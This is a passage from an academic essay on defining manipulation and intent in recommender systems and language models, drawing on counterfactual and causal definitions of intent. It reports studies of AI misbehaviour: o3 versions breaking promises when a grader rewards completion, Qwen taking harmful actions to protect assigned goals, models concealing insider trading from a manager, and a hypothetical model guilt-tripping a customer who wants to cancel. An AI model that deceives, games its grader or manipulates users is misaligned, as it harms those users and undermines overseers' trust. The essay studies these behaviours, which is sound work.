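Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a more exact way to tell whether a recommender has learned to use its influence. Influence that is *learnable* in their sense may remain unlearned, so they add a second definition. Let π be the policy that the system actually learned. Let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system *exploits* its influence if and only if there is at least one state s in which the two policies recommend different things:

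π(s) ≠ π′(s)

A small example shows how the test works. A platform makes two recommendations to a user, each time choosing between an article on gardening and an article on politics, and its reward is the number of clicks. The platform's record includes what it has already shown her. She clicks on gardening articles 40 per cent of the time. She clicks on a first political article only 30 per cent of the time, but merely seeing it stirs her up, and her chance of clicking on a second one is 70 per cent. In the comparison world nothing stirs her up, and the chance stays at 30 per cent. The expected numbers of clicks are:

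| Recommendations | Actual world | World without influence |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gardening, politics | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Politics, gardening | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Politics, politics | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If training finds the best policy in each world, the actual recommender opens with politics and its counterpart opens with gardening. The actual recommender takes a worse first step because of the article's effect on the user. Since the two policies differ, the actual recommender exploits its influence. The test requires no claim about what the recommender represents or wants, and it gives a concrete way to distinguish using an influence from merely having one.

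The test can also go wrong in both directions. It misses influence that benefits the system whenever the system had sufficient reason to act the same way without that influence. Suppose the user's initial chance of clicking on politics is 50 per cent instead of 30, and seeing one article still raises it to 70. Politics is now the better choice at every step in both worlds, so the policies are the same. According to the test, the recommender does not exploit its influence, even though it still agitates the user and gets extra clicks as a result.

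The opposite error occurs with the original numbers if the recommender optimizes only for the next click. It opens with gardening in both worlds. During training, however, it sometimes tries a political article at random, and in the actual world it learns that users who have just seen one tend to click on another. It therefore recommends politics to those users, while its counterpart recommends gardening. Because the policies differ, the recommender exploits its influence under the definition, although it never steers anyone and only follows a change that it caused by accident. Comparing only the opening recommendations would fix the two-step example, but in a feed that someone has used for years, almost every state comes after some earlier influence.

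The comparison also has a practical limit. Nobody can retrain a platform's recommender on people whose preferences cannot change, so the comparison requires simulated users, such as those Kasirzadeh and Evans built for their own experiment.

### Reward and what a system pursues

The idea that a system pursues its incentive may rest on a misunderstanding of reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a trained system optimises for. Reward reinforces the computations that led to it, and these may concern something else. In a later post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he compares this to the way people come to value their friends and interests long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. If he is right, reward explains how the feed came to behave as it does, but this does not show that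 the feed pursues viewing time, let alone changes in people that increase it.

A system trained on an incentive may not learn to pursue it. In a well-known experiment, designers rewarded a system for collecting a coin in a video game, and in training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Similarly, alarming videos might earn a feed reward in training because they make people anxious, but the feed might learn to pick videos with shouting and red captions. Its behavior in training would look the same as if it had learned to pick videos that make people anxious.

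Part of the reply is that the as-if definition never required the system to want reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Turner for the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without representing reward. Incentive-based intent is compatible with this, since it concerns a pattern in how the system treats people, and reward is used only to explain that pattern. The coin example is still a problem, though. If the feed goes on showing shouting and red captions to people whom they no longer affect, then it was never acting as if it were pursuing their anxiety, and was only repeating a habit that used to earn reward. Finding this out requires observing the feed in situations where the habit doesn't make people anxious, and training records will contain few of those.

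It also matters whether the system is still learning. *Two notions of a goal*, a post that responds to Turner, distinguishes the states that a system's actions aim at from the metric by which its learning measures success, and argues that reward is a goal only in the second sense. A system that has finished training acts on the targets it has acquired, while one that keeps learning during use also revises those targets in response to reward, so habits that no longer lead to reward tend to fade. A feed that its operator updates every day is therefore a better candidate for incentive-based intent than a copy that is no longer updated, even if both currently make the same recommendations.

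There is now some evidence that trained systems can track reward itself. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They further trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when they implied that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

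These results don't refute Turner, who denies that reward becomes the goal by definition. He has also grown less sceptical about language models, because they already know what rewards are when reinforcement learning begins. But the results do show that "acting as if in pursuit of reward" is more than a figure of speech for some models. The experiment concerned coding, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in one kind of task and not in another, so it leaves open how such models treat the people they talk to. A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers when the grader rewards what the developers want, and the researchers could tell them apart only by intervening. A "fully behavioural" account of intent will therefore need to include how a system would behave under such interventions.

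### Manipulation learned from text

Another difficulty, mentioned in the last section, is that a language model can learn manipulative language by predicting human writing, when nobody's reaction affects its loss. Imagine a company puts such a model on the cancellation page of a photo service, just to answer questions. A customer writes that she wants to leave. The model was trained on many such conversations and continues this one as a determined sales agent would. It tells her how sad the team will be. When she insists, it suggests that she could lose pictures of her children, and when she hesitates, it presses the point.

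If manipulation requires that training rewarded influence on people, this case is not manipulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison leads to the same conclusion, because the training text would be the same whether or not the model's own words could affect anyone. Kenton and colleagues' definition is also hard to apply here, even though it was designed for language systems. The customer's decision to stay does not lower the model's loss, so it does not benefit the model unless one infers from the model's behaviour an objective such as keeping customers.

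The as-if clause handles the case well. The model changes tactics when one fails and stops when it succeeds, as a system with an incentive to keep her would. This holds even if the model only imitates pursuit, because an accurate imitation of someone pursuing a goal has to include the persistence and the changes of tactic, and the behavioural lens does not distinguish such an imitation from real pursuit. It is also hard to attribute the intent to the people who wrote the original conversations, since they never addressed this customer or chose what to say to her next.

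Locating intent in training was attractive because engineers can inspect a reward, whereas intentions are obscure. If the definition also covers systems that merely behave as if they had the relevant incentive, the actual incentive becomes evidence of intent rather than part of what intent is. Someone who wants to keep the tie to training can require a real incentive and accept that the cancellation model does something else, perhaps reciting manipulation, though the customer would be unlikely to notice the difference.

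### How much "as if" leaves open

Any behaviour fits some objective. Whatever a recommender does, one can make up an objective that rewards doing exactly that in each situation, and the recommender then acts as if it were pursuing that objective perfectly. If such objectives count, the system acts as if it were pursuing every influence it has on a person, so the definition excludes none of them.

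One answer is to count only objectives that describe the behaviour compactly. "Keep this user watching for as long as possible" is short and might predict a feed's choices in millions of situations. The made-up objective is as long as the full list of those choices and predicts nothing beyond it. A recommender that chooses at random may sometimes upset people, but no short objective about upsetting them predicts its choices better than "it picks at random". A lookup table that lists the same choices as a manipulative feed fits the same short objective, so the definition has to treat the two alike. Many people will find it strange to ascribe intent to a table. Someone who accepts the behavioural lens can reply that it would be stranger for the verdict to depend on how the choices are stored, since users see the same videos either way.

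Compactness settles these cases because they differ so much, but it helps much less with the feed and its anxious user. "It shows her what she will watch longest" and "it makes her anxious so that she will watch longer" are both short, and they predict the same recommendations on most evenings. Only the second describes an attempt to change her. Choosing between them requires knowing what the feed would do if no video could change how anxious she was. Later formal definitions of intent build on this kind of comparison.

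## Intent as the reason for a choice of behaviour

Computer scientists have developed formal definitions on which an agent (anything that chooses among actions) intends an outcome if causing it was the agent's reason for its choice. These definitions draw on how people judge one another's intentions. A man who says he visits his aunt for her company, and not for her house, becomes easier to believe if she signs the house over to him and he keeps visiting. Similarly, if a feed shows its user alarming videos to make her anxious *so that* she will watch longer, it loses a reason to show them once she is certain to be anxious anyway.

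### Causal models and criminal law

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention using a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for how they depend on one another. The agent assigns each possible state of the world a probability and each outcome a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is. The agent intends to affect a variable by an action if some other action would be at least as good when the variable is guaranteed to take the value that the chosen action gives it.

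In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it made no difference to Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it made no difference to Sibella. He therefore intends Rufus's death and not hers. Suppose instead that Louis wants both of them dead. If either death were certain anyway, the other would still give him a reason to plant the bomb, so testing one outcome at a time would imply that he intends neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by looking for the smallest set of variables that together account for the choice and counting everything in that set as intended.

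Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on the *reference set*, the alternatives to which the action is compared. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would not impress her, he intends only to impress her, since he would earn the money either way.

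Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the model's choice of variables. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man whose body stops it before it can reach five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, that person intends the death as well.

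*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) sets out what a definition of intent must satisfy to match criminal law. An agent can intend only results that it foresees, based on its own beliefs, but those results need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit. Intent also doesn't depend on success. Whoever intends an end also intends the necessary means, as an English court held in 1960 about a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption.

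The law also recognises *oblique intent*, which covers side effects that the agent knows to be virtually certain. Someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money does not aim to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. A companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to such cases. By this standard, a feed could obliquely intend to ruin its users' sleep, but only if it foresaw the effect. Ashton points out that some reinforcement learning systems make no explicit predictions about the results of their actions.

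### Whether another action would do as well

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) build on both pieces of work in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, seeking a more precise definition than Carroll and colleagues' phrase "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive". Under their basic definition, an agent intends its action to cause an outcome if an alternative action would be just as good for the agent, provided that the alternative were certain to lead to the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but would not want to if they were going to grow anyway, so she intends them to grow.

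In their main example of a side effect, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 100 to him and losing the garage costs him 20, so the fire leaves him 80 better off than doing nothing. If he were certain to get the payout without a fire, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not set the fire, so he intends to collect the payout. If Alice's car were certain to burn anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still prefer the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, although he knows the fire will destroy it.

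A court might find that Bob obliquely intended the damage to the car, but Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what the agent aims at, including the steps towards its goal. For example, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already there.

People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and she would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore use the smallest set of outcomes sufficient to explain a choice, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner did. Alice's set contains all three benefits but not the charity newsletter she also receives.

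An agent may also intend an outcome in some situations and not in others. For example, a spy might send false signals to lure submarines into minefields. If a signal fails to arrive and the submarine enters a minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he sent.

The full definition applies to whole policies. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes Y in the situations W if some alternative policy π̂ in the reference set satisfies

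E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}]

and no smaller set of outcomes or situations would do. The left side is the utility that the agent can expect from its actual policy. The right side is what it could expect from the alternative if, in the situations W, the outcomes Y were certain to turn out as they do under π. Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention, because the expectations come from the agent's own model of the world.

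### Comedy, drama and addictive content

Ward and colleagues apply the definition to a recommender in an example adapted from Kasirzadeh and Evans. A user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the recommender can infer which. It can show her comedy, drama or something addictive. She watches the genre she prefers, and she always watches addictive content. The recommender's utility is 1 if she watches and 0 if she doesn't. The expected utility is 1 both for a *helpful* policy, which shows her the genre she prefers, and for an *addictive* policy, which always shows her addictive content.

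A policy of always showing comedy has an expected utility of only 0.5, because the user switches off when she prefers drama. If she were certain to watch in those cases too, the policy's expected utility would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, the same as the addictive policy's. The recommender therefore intends her to watch, but only in the cases where she prefers drama, because she would have watched comedy under either policy when she prefers it.

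The result changes if the alternative is the helpful policy. That policy already earns 1, so it does as well as the addictive one even if nothing is certain in advance, and wanting her to watch cannot explain why the recommender chose one over the other. The verdicts for three alternatives are as follows:

| Alternative policy | Its expected utility | When she must be certain to watch for it to do as well | Does the addictive policy intend her to watch? |
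|---|---|---|---|
| Always comedy | 0.5 | When she prefers drama | Yes, when she prefers drama |
| Always the genre she does not prefer | 0 | Every time | Yes, every time |
| Helpful | 1 | Never | No |

Ward and colleagues conclude that the addictive recommender intends her to watch, because any policy would be just as good if she were certain to watch. They do not specify a reference set, but their conclusion depends on one. If the set contains both "always comedy" and the helpful policy, the recommender has no such intent under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, which compares the action with the best alternative. Ward and colleagues require only that *some* alternative meets the condition, so under their version the recommender seems to intend her to watch even with this set.

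A harmless and equally profitable option could count against intent because the definition concerns what explains a choice. If a shopkeeper cheats his customers when honest trade would pay just as well, profit does not explain why he cheats. He must have some other reason, or none. This result may seem perverse, since many people would think worse of him because he could have made as much money honestly.

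The helpful policy intends her to watch in the same sense, because it also earns 1 and its comparison with "always comedy" comes out the same. An intention to keep people watching therefore can't be what makes a recommender manipulative, since a recommender that serves its users well may also have it.

The model can separate the two policies only if it has a variable for the content's effect on the user. The two-step platform from the last section has one, because a first political article stirs its user up and makes her more likely to click on a second. Showing politics twice brought the most expected clicks, 1.0. If she were certain to be stirred up whatever came first, gardening (0.4) and then politics (0.7) would bring more, 1.1. So the recommender that opens with politics intends to stir her up.

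This also helps with the case that Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison of trained policies misses, in which her chance of clicking on the first political article is 50 per cent. Showing politics twice then brings 1.2 expected clicks, while gardening followed by politics brings 0.9. Making her agitation certain raises the gardening-first total to 1.1, which is still below 1.2. Also holding her chance of a first click at 50 per cent raises it to 1.2, and neither change is enough without the other. Her agitation is therefore one of two joint reasons for the policy, as the tax deduction was one of Alice's reasons for giving.

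By the same test, the mathematics tutor intends to change its student, because it would have no reason to prefer the exercises it sets if she were certain to understand fractions anyway. An intention to change someone is therefore no better than an incentive at distinguishing manipulation from teaching.

### The path from decision to utility

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility. Everitt and colleagues proved the same graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives. If the decision does not affect the outcome, the outcome is the same under either policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing. If the outcome does not affect utility, guaranteeing it does not change what the agent gains or loses. In both cases the outcome can be dropped from the set of reasons, and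 so it must be, because the definition requires that set to be as small as possible.

In Bob's case, a path runs from the fire through the payout to his utility, but the path from the fire to Alice's car ends at the car. If he disliked Alice and enjoyed her loss, the diagram would need an arrow from the car to his utility, and he might then intend to destroy the car. As with control incentives, the converse theorem guarantees only that the intent would arise for *some* numbers and, here, some policy.

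Control incentives and intent have identical graphical tests, but they are different concepts. A control incentive concerns what the best policies would gain or lose by controlling a variable, whereas intent concerns the policy the agent actually follows, which may be a bad one. An engineer looking for incentives draws a diagram of the environment as it is, but the diagram for subjective intention shows the agent's model of the environment, so removing a path from the environment doesn't remove the intention of an agent that still believes the path is there.

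Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. They consider this an improvement on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of intending to *bring about* a particular result, which selects the best result the agent thinks possible. Suppose the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and this earns the recommender more than anything else could. On the older definition, the recommender intends her to watch only when she is asleep, although it cannot influence whether she falls asleep. On the newer one, it intends her to watch only when its choice makes a difference.

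### Intent without access to beliefs

It is hard to find out what causal model a trained system uses, if it uses one at all. Ward and colleagues therefore add a *behavioural* definition that requires no knowledge of the system's beliefs or goals. They write Γ for a rule that gives the policy the system would follow in each possible environment. An observer compares its policy in the actual environment M with its policy in an environment where certain outcomes are fixed in advance:

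Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W})

If the policies differ, and no smaller set of fixed outcomes or situations would make them differ, the system behaviourally intends those outcomes.

The behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system has the best possible policy in every such environment and chooses π over an alternative only when π brings strictly more utility. The second condition is needed because an old policy may remain as good as any other once the purpose it served is secure. Alice might keep watering plants that no longer need it if she lost nothing by it, and an observer would then wrongly conclude that she had never intended them to grow. The addictive recommender violates this condition if the helpful policy is among its alternatives, because choosing addictive content over helpful content brings it no extra utility.

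Simple devices can pass the behavioural test. A thermostat stops heating when the room is certain to stay warm, so it behaviourally intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent. (Whether such intent is real or only a useful description is a further question.)

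The test is hard to apply to a feed in practice because a feed chooses videos based on a record of its user's behaviour. If someone arranged for the user to be anxious whatever she saw, that record might not change for some time. Meanwhile, a feed that had finished training would keep recommending the same videos, whatever the reason they had earned reward during training. An experimenter could retrain the feed in the altered environment, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison, or give it some signal that the outcome is certain. The two methods can give different results, because retraining tests what training rewards and a signal tests what the trained system responds to.

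### CoinRun and GPT-4

In the video game CoinRun, a system learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* because the system kept its skills in new levels but used them to pursue something other than what its designers had rewarded. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin directly in front of the system, it carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues infer that it had not intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own. A complete test would have to check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which they consider infeasible.

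Another system had trained on levels with coins in many different places. It did not head for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin. Both systems had an incentive to collect coins, but only the second learned to act in order to get them.

Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding statements to the prompt that made an outcome certain. In one exchange, a user thinks he is having a heart attack and wonders whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is already on its way, it recommends the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical help.

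In another exchange, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if the user had suggested an apple. It therefore intended the user to say "banana", not "apple". When the prompt specified that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 worked towards "monkey" first and then "banana", which suggests that it intended the means as well as the end. This test is the closest of them all to manipulation, since the user doesn't know what the hints are for. But the aim came from the prompt. Training may have rewarded GPT-4 for following instructions, but it is very unlikely to have rewarded it for getting people to say "banana".

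The method produced a result few people would accept when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence made the outcome "the user knows how to make C-4" certain, and GPT-4's behaviour changed, so a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user to make explosives.

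Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the extra sentence corrected its understanding and it had never intended to teach anyone. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they think it may be correct to ascribe intent after all. Under either explanation, the extra sentence did more than make an outcome certain. The ambulance example raises a similar doubt, because a patient who has already called for help may seem safer to advise about aspirin.

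This problem extends beyond a single prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) notes that an agent with a wrong belief about its situation can behave similarly to one that prefers a bad result. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that differences between an agent's internal model and its real environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about the agent's goals.

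It is also uncertain how closely language models meet the conditions under which the two definitions agree. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close, because it adapts to a wide range of tasks. But *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most of the Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI models it covered did not fully use their abilities to pursue an assigned goal. If a model does not change its behaviour when an outcome becomes certain, it may not have intended that outcome, or it may not have used its ability to adapt.

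### Tests on newer models

Later experiments have varied models' reasons in other ways. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Ward and colleagues' method. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, which in effect guaranteed an open path, the model collected the key in only 17 per cent of runs. It had therefore mostly been collecting the key to get through the door.

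The remaining 17 per cent are harder to interpret. In the version without a door, three-quarters of the model's inefficient moves were towards the key, so it seems to move towards keys even when they are useless. If a definition only considers whether a policy changes or not, there is no obvious way to use it to describe a model that usually acts for a reason but sometimes acts from something like habit. A measure of degree might suit such cases better. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a quantitative measure of intention for systems that act in a Markov decision process.

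In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied how much was at stake. They gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal that it could preserve only by doing something harmful. They also had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity, and used its answers to place each on a scale. Added together, the two scales explained more than half of the variation in the model's choices in conflicts held back from the analysis. Giving the model a more important goal made it more likely to choose the harmful action, as one would expect if protecting the goal was among its reasons. In simulated office tasks, low rates of harm came mostly from runs in which the model never reached a decision, rather than from refusals, so a low rate is weak evidence that a model would not choose a harmful action.

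A regular pattern in a model's behaviour is weak evidence of its reasons unless the experiment also varies what the model would gain from that behaviour. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 language models puzzles about whether one person could contact another through a chain of acquaintances. Some chains were complete and others had a missing link. They argue that a model whose only objective is to be correct should do equally well on both kinds, so they treat a consistent bias towards one answer as a sign of a hidden objective and call its size the "Deceptive Intention Score". They acknowledge that a high score alone can't distinguish a lie from a systematic mistake, and they combine it with a measure of how often a model contradicts its own answer to an easier question. But the study doesn't vary what a model would gain from a wrong answer, so the bias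 may have no purpose.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, makes a similar criticism and then tests whether a person's knowledge affects what a model prefers to tell them. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B played a trading system that had used inside information. The system's manager, Amy, asked whether it had received any such information. In some versions she already knew the answer, so a denial could not keep it from her. On average, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when she did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The differences were 59 and 25 points when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. Still, the models' preferences depended to some extent on whether Amy already knew, and this is closer to an intention to manipulate than collecting a key is.

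Shkolnikov next told the models that the trading system's objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment would save the profits or forfeit them. A model acting on that objective should conceal less when concealment loses money. With positively framed questions, the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the profits and by 3 points when it forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points, respectively. The effect was smaller when concealment lost money but did not reverse, so the models may have been playing the role of a ruthless trader more than pursuing returns. This comparison was exploratory, and checks on whether the models had taken in the payoffs did not meet the required standard.

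Shkolnikov concludes that even a model whose preferences respond to what another person knows may have no deceptive objective of its own, because the objective could have come from the prompt or from training data. He compares such a model to someone who reads out a misleading script. The comparison works well for the trader, whose role the prompt supplied, and for GPT-4's pursuit of "banana", but less well against accounts that base intent on training. Those accounts treat a strategy that the system learned because it earned reward as the system's own in the relevant sense, even if it did not arise independently of training.

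## Manipulation explained by its effects, without intent

Accounts based on training still require manipulation to be intentional, but they relax what counts as an intention. Rival accounts drop this requirement and hold that whether a feed manipulates its user depends on what its influence does to her, or on why it influences her in that way.

### Judging the influence alone

Two accounts from 2014 describe manipulation only by the influence itself, without mentioning what the influencer is trying to do. For the philosopher Anne Barnhill, manipulating someone means directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for such states, in a way that is probably not in her interest. For Allen Wood, manipulation influences people's choices by bypassing or subverting their rational decision-making.

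Barnhill's ideals resemble Noggle's, but Noggle defined his by the influencer's own beliefs. One of her cases, which the philosopher Klenk (2021) retells in *(Online) manipulation*, shows the difference. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father Mike thinks the city is too dangerous. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and he sincerely thinks she ought to feel very guilty about worrying them. She feels guilty and cancels. On Noggle's 1996 account, Mike seems not to manipulate her, since he is moving her towards what he regards as the right emotion. Barnhill thinks he does, and quite openly. The disadvantage of her approach is that a theorist must decide which beliefs and emotions are right, whereas Noggle, as Graff points out, could leave that to the manipulator.

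Accounts based on effects can distinguish the mathematics tutor from the system that converts Bob, because the student ends up understanding fractions while Bob ends up believing conspiracy theories. An incentive or intention to change someone could not distinguish the two systems.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney proposes a similar account for language models, in which a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, roughly with better information and time to think. He intends this as part of a stricter standard for AI-generated content than people ordinarily apply to one another. Wrongly counting some innocent statements as manipulative is acceptable in a strict standard for one kind of product, but not in a general definition of manipulation.

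In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) offer counterexamples to accounts that consider only the influence. In one, somebody mistakes mud for a crack. If the mud is on her car's windscreen, for example, she may pay for a repair she doesn't need. In another, a stranger resembles someone's former partner, as in the story of Daniel. Neither the mud nor the stranger manipulates anyone. The mud is mainly a problem for Barnhill's account, because it produces a false belief even though the driver's reasoning may be faultless. The stranger is a problem for Wood's account too, because the sight of her bypasses Daniel's reasoning.

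### Influence that occurs because it works

Pepp and colleagues repair the account by adding a condition. An action by a person or machine that influences somebody is manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to influence her, or people relevantly like her, in that way. The mud and the stranger's face don't meet this condition, because the mud's resemblance to a crack doesn't explain why it is on the windscreen, and the face's effect on Daniel doesn't explain why he sees it. But suppose a bar's advertising software tests hundreds of photographs, finds a face that brings former drinkers back, and shows it to Daniel. This face may affect him exactly as the stranger's did, but he sees it because of that effect.

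The words "relevantly like her" extend the condition to new users. If a feed has learned from thousands of other people that alarming videos hold the attention of a certain kind of viewer, the condition covers the first such video it shows to a viewer of that kind who has just joined. The condition is necessary for manipulation but not sufficient. The tutor chooses exercises because they change students' beliefs, but it doesn't manipulate students if it changes those beliefs by engaging their reasoning.

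Graff, who rejects manipulation as the basis for criticizing feeds, still thinks this condition sorts a difficult pair of cases correctly. Alice has spent the evening on Sharely, a fictional platform, looking at photographs of her friends at parties, and she feels dissatisfied with her own life. In one version, Sharely then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two. In the other, her friend Brandon happens to invite her to the same concert, and she agrees for the same poor reasons. Brandon would have sent his message whatever her mood, whereas Sharely's algorithm shows the advertisement at that moment because users like Alice tend to click on it after seeing such photographs.

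The explanatory condition also simplifies the case of Joan, Kate Manne's character whose extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty. Defenders of the intention condition have to attribute an unconscious intention to her. The explanatory condition only requires knowing whether she gives such presents partly because they have this effect. If she would give the same presents to relatives who were simply delighted, her relatives' guilt doesn't explain her generosity.

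Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to understand the claim that machines manipulate people:

- The claim may be literally true under the concept of manipulation that people already have.
- It may be loose talk, in which people speak as if machines manipulated them.
- The existing concept may suit machines badly, so that people should change it.

They tentatively favour changing the concept. Most philosophers treat intention as part of manipulation, so it is hard to maintain that the existing concept already covers the Instagram algorithm. It is also hard to explain "the algorithm manipulates us" as loose talk for "the engineers manipulate us", because the engineer in that example had no idea what the algorithm would do. In their Cardiff University post, the same philosophers add that people need the concept to assign responsibility for harm and prevent some of it. They argue that a concept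 that doesn't require intention would let people call the algorithm the manipulator, stop searching for a guilty engineer and expect companies to take suitable precautions before releasing such systems.

That argument is more convincing about prevention than about responsibility. Calling the algorithm the manipulator does not by itself make the company responsible for it. The company's duty to take precautions needs another basis, such as a general duty not to release dangerous products, and that duty would then apply whether or not the algorithm's behaviour was called manipulation.

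### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's account of manipulation also doesn't require bad intentions, but it isn't based on effects. In his 2021 version, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. This still required an aim in the ordinary sense. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, allows goals to be understood functionally, so that animals, automated systems and even simple artefacts can have them. An influence is then manipulative if its function is to affect someone and the purpose of revealing reasons to her doesn't explain its form. For example, the "watch next" suggestion on a video site has the function of keeping people watching, and the site would suggest an extremist video as readily as a lecture if it kept them watching equally well.

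Klenk calls this the *indifference view*. He illustrates it with the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. Klenk thinks she is still manipulative, although the voters may be better informed afterwards. In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, Klenk (2023) says explicitly that manipulation depends on why the influencer chose the method, not on how it affects the other person. A sincere attempt to reveal reasons is therefore not manipulation even if it fails, and an attempt to do something else may be manipulation even if it happens to reveal reasons.

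The view therefore has trouble with the mathematics tutor. The tutor is rewarded when test results improve, so it explains fractions well only because good explanations raise scores. If mindless drilling raised them more, it would switch to drilling, much as the politician would switch to slander. One could reply that revealing reasons is part of the tutor's function, because its designers chose test results as a measure of understanding. But a feed's designer could make the same defence if they believed that watch time measured how worthwhile people found a video.

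Klenk suggests a practical test: compare what a system did with what it would have done if its aim had been to reveal reasons. A difference would be a sign of indifference. This could work for a feed, but it would not detect the politician's indifference, because her speeches are the same as an honest candidate's. Klenk also suggests that revealing reasons need not be the influencer's only or main motive, but that it should lead to the same choice of method across a range of possible situations. The politician fails this condition because she would drop her arguments as soon as they stopped winning votes.

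Klenk admits that his view may make all generative AI manipulative, in which case it would not help separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. A model that only predicts text might not count as manipulative, since it was not trained to affect readers. It is less clear how any system trained to change what people do could avoid the label, unless its developers found a way to reward it for revealing reasons.

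### Selected functions and training incentives

Both accounts explain something by its effects, a kind of explanation that philosophers of biology have studied in detail. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise, so pumping is the heart's function. In 1984, Ruth Millikan tied function to a history of copying. Roughly, a thing's function is an effect that earlier things of its kind had and that helps explain why they were reproduced. On her account, a thing can have a function it never performs, as most sperm do, since their function is to fertilise an egg and very few ever do so.

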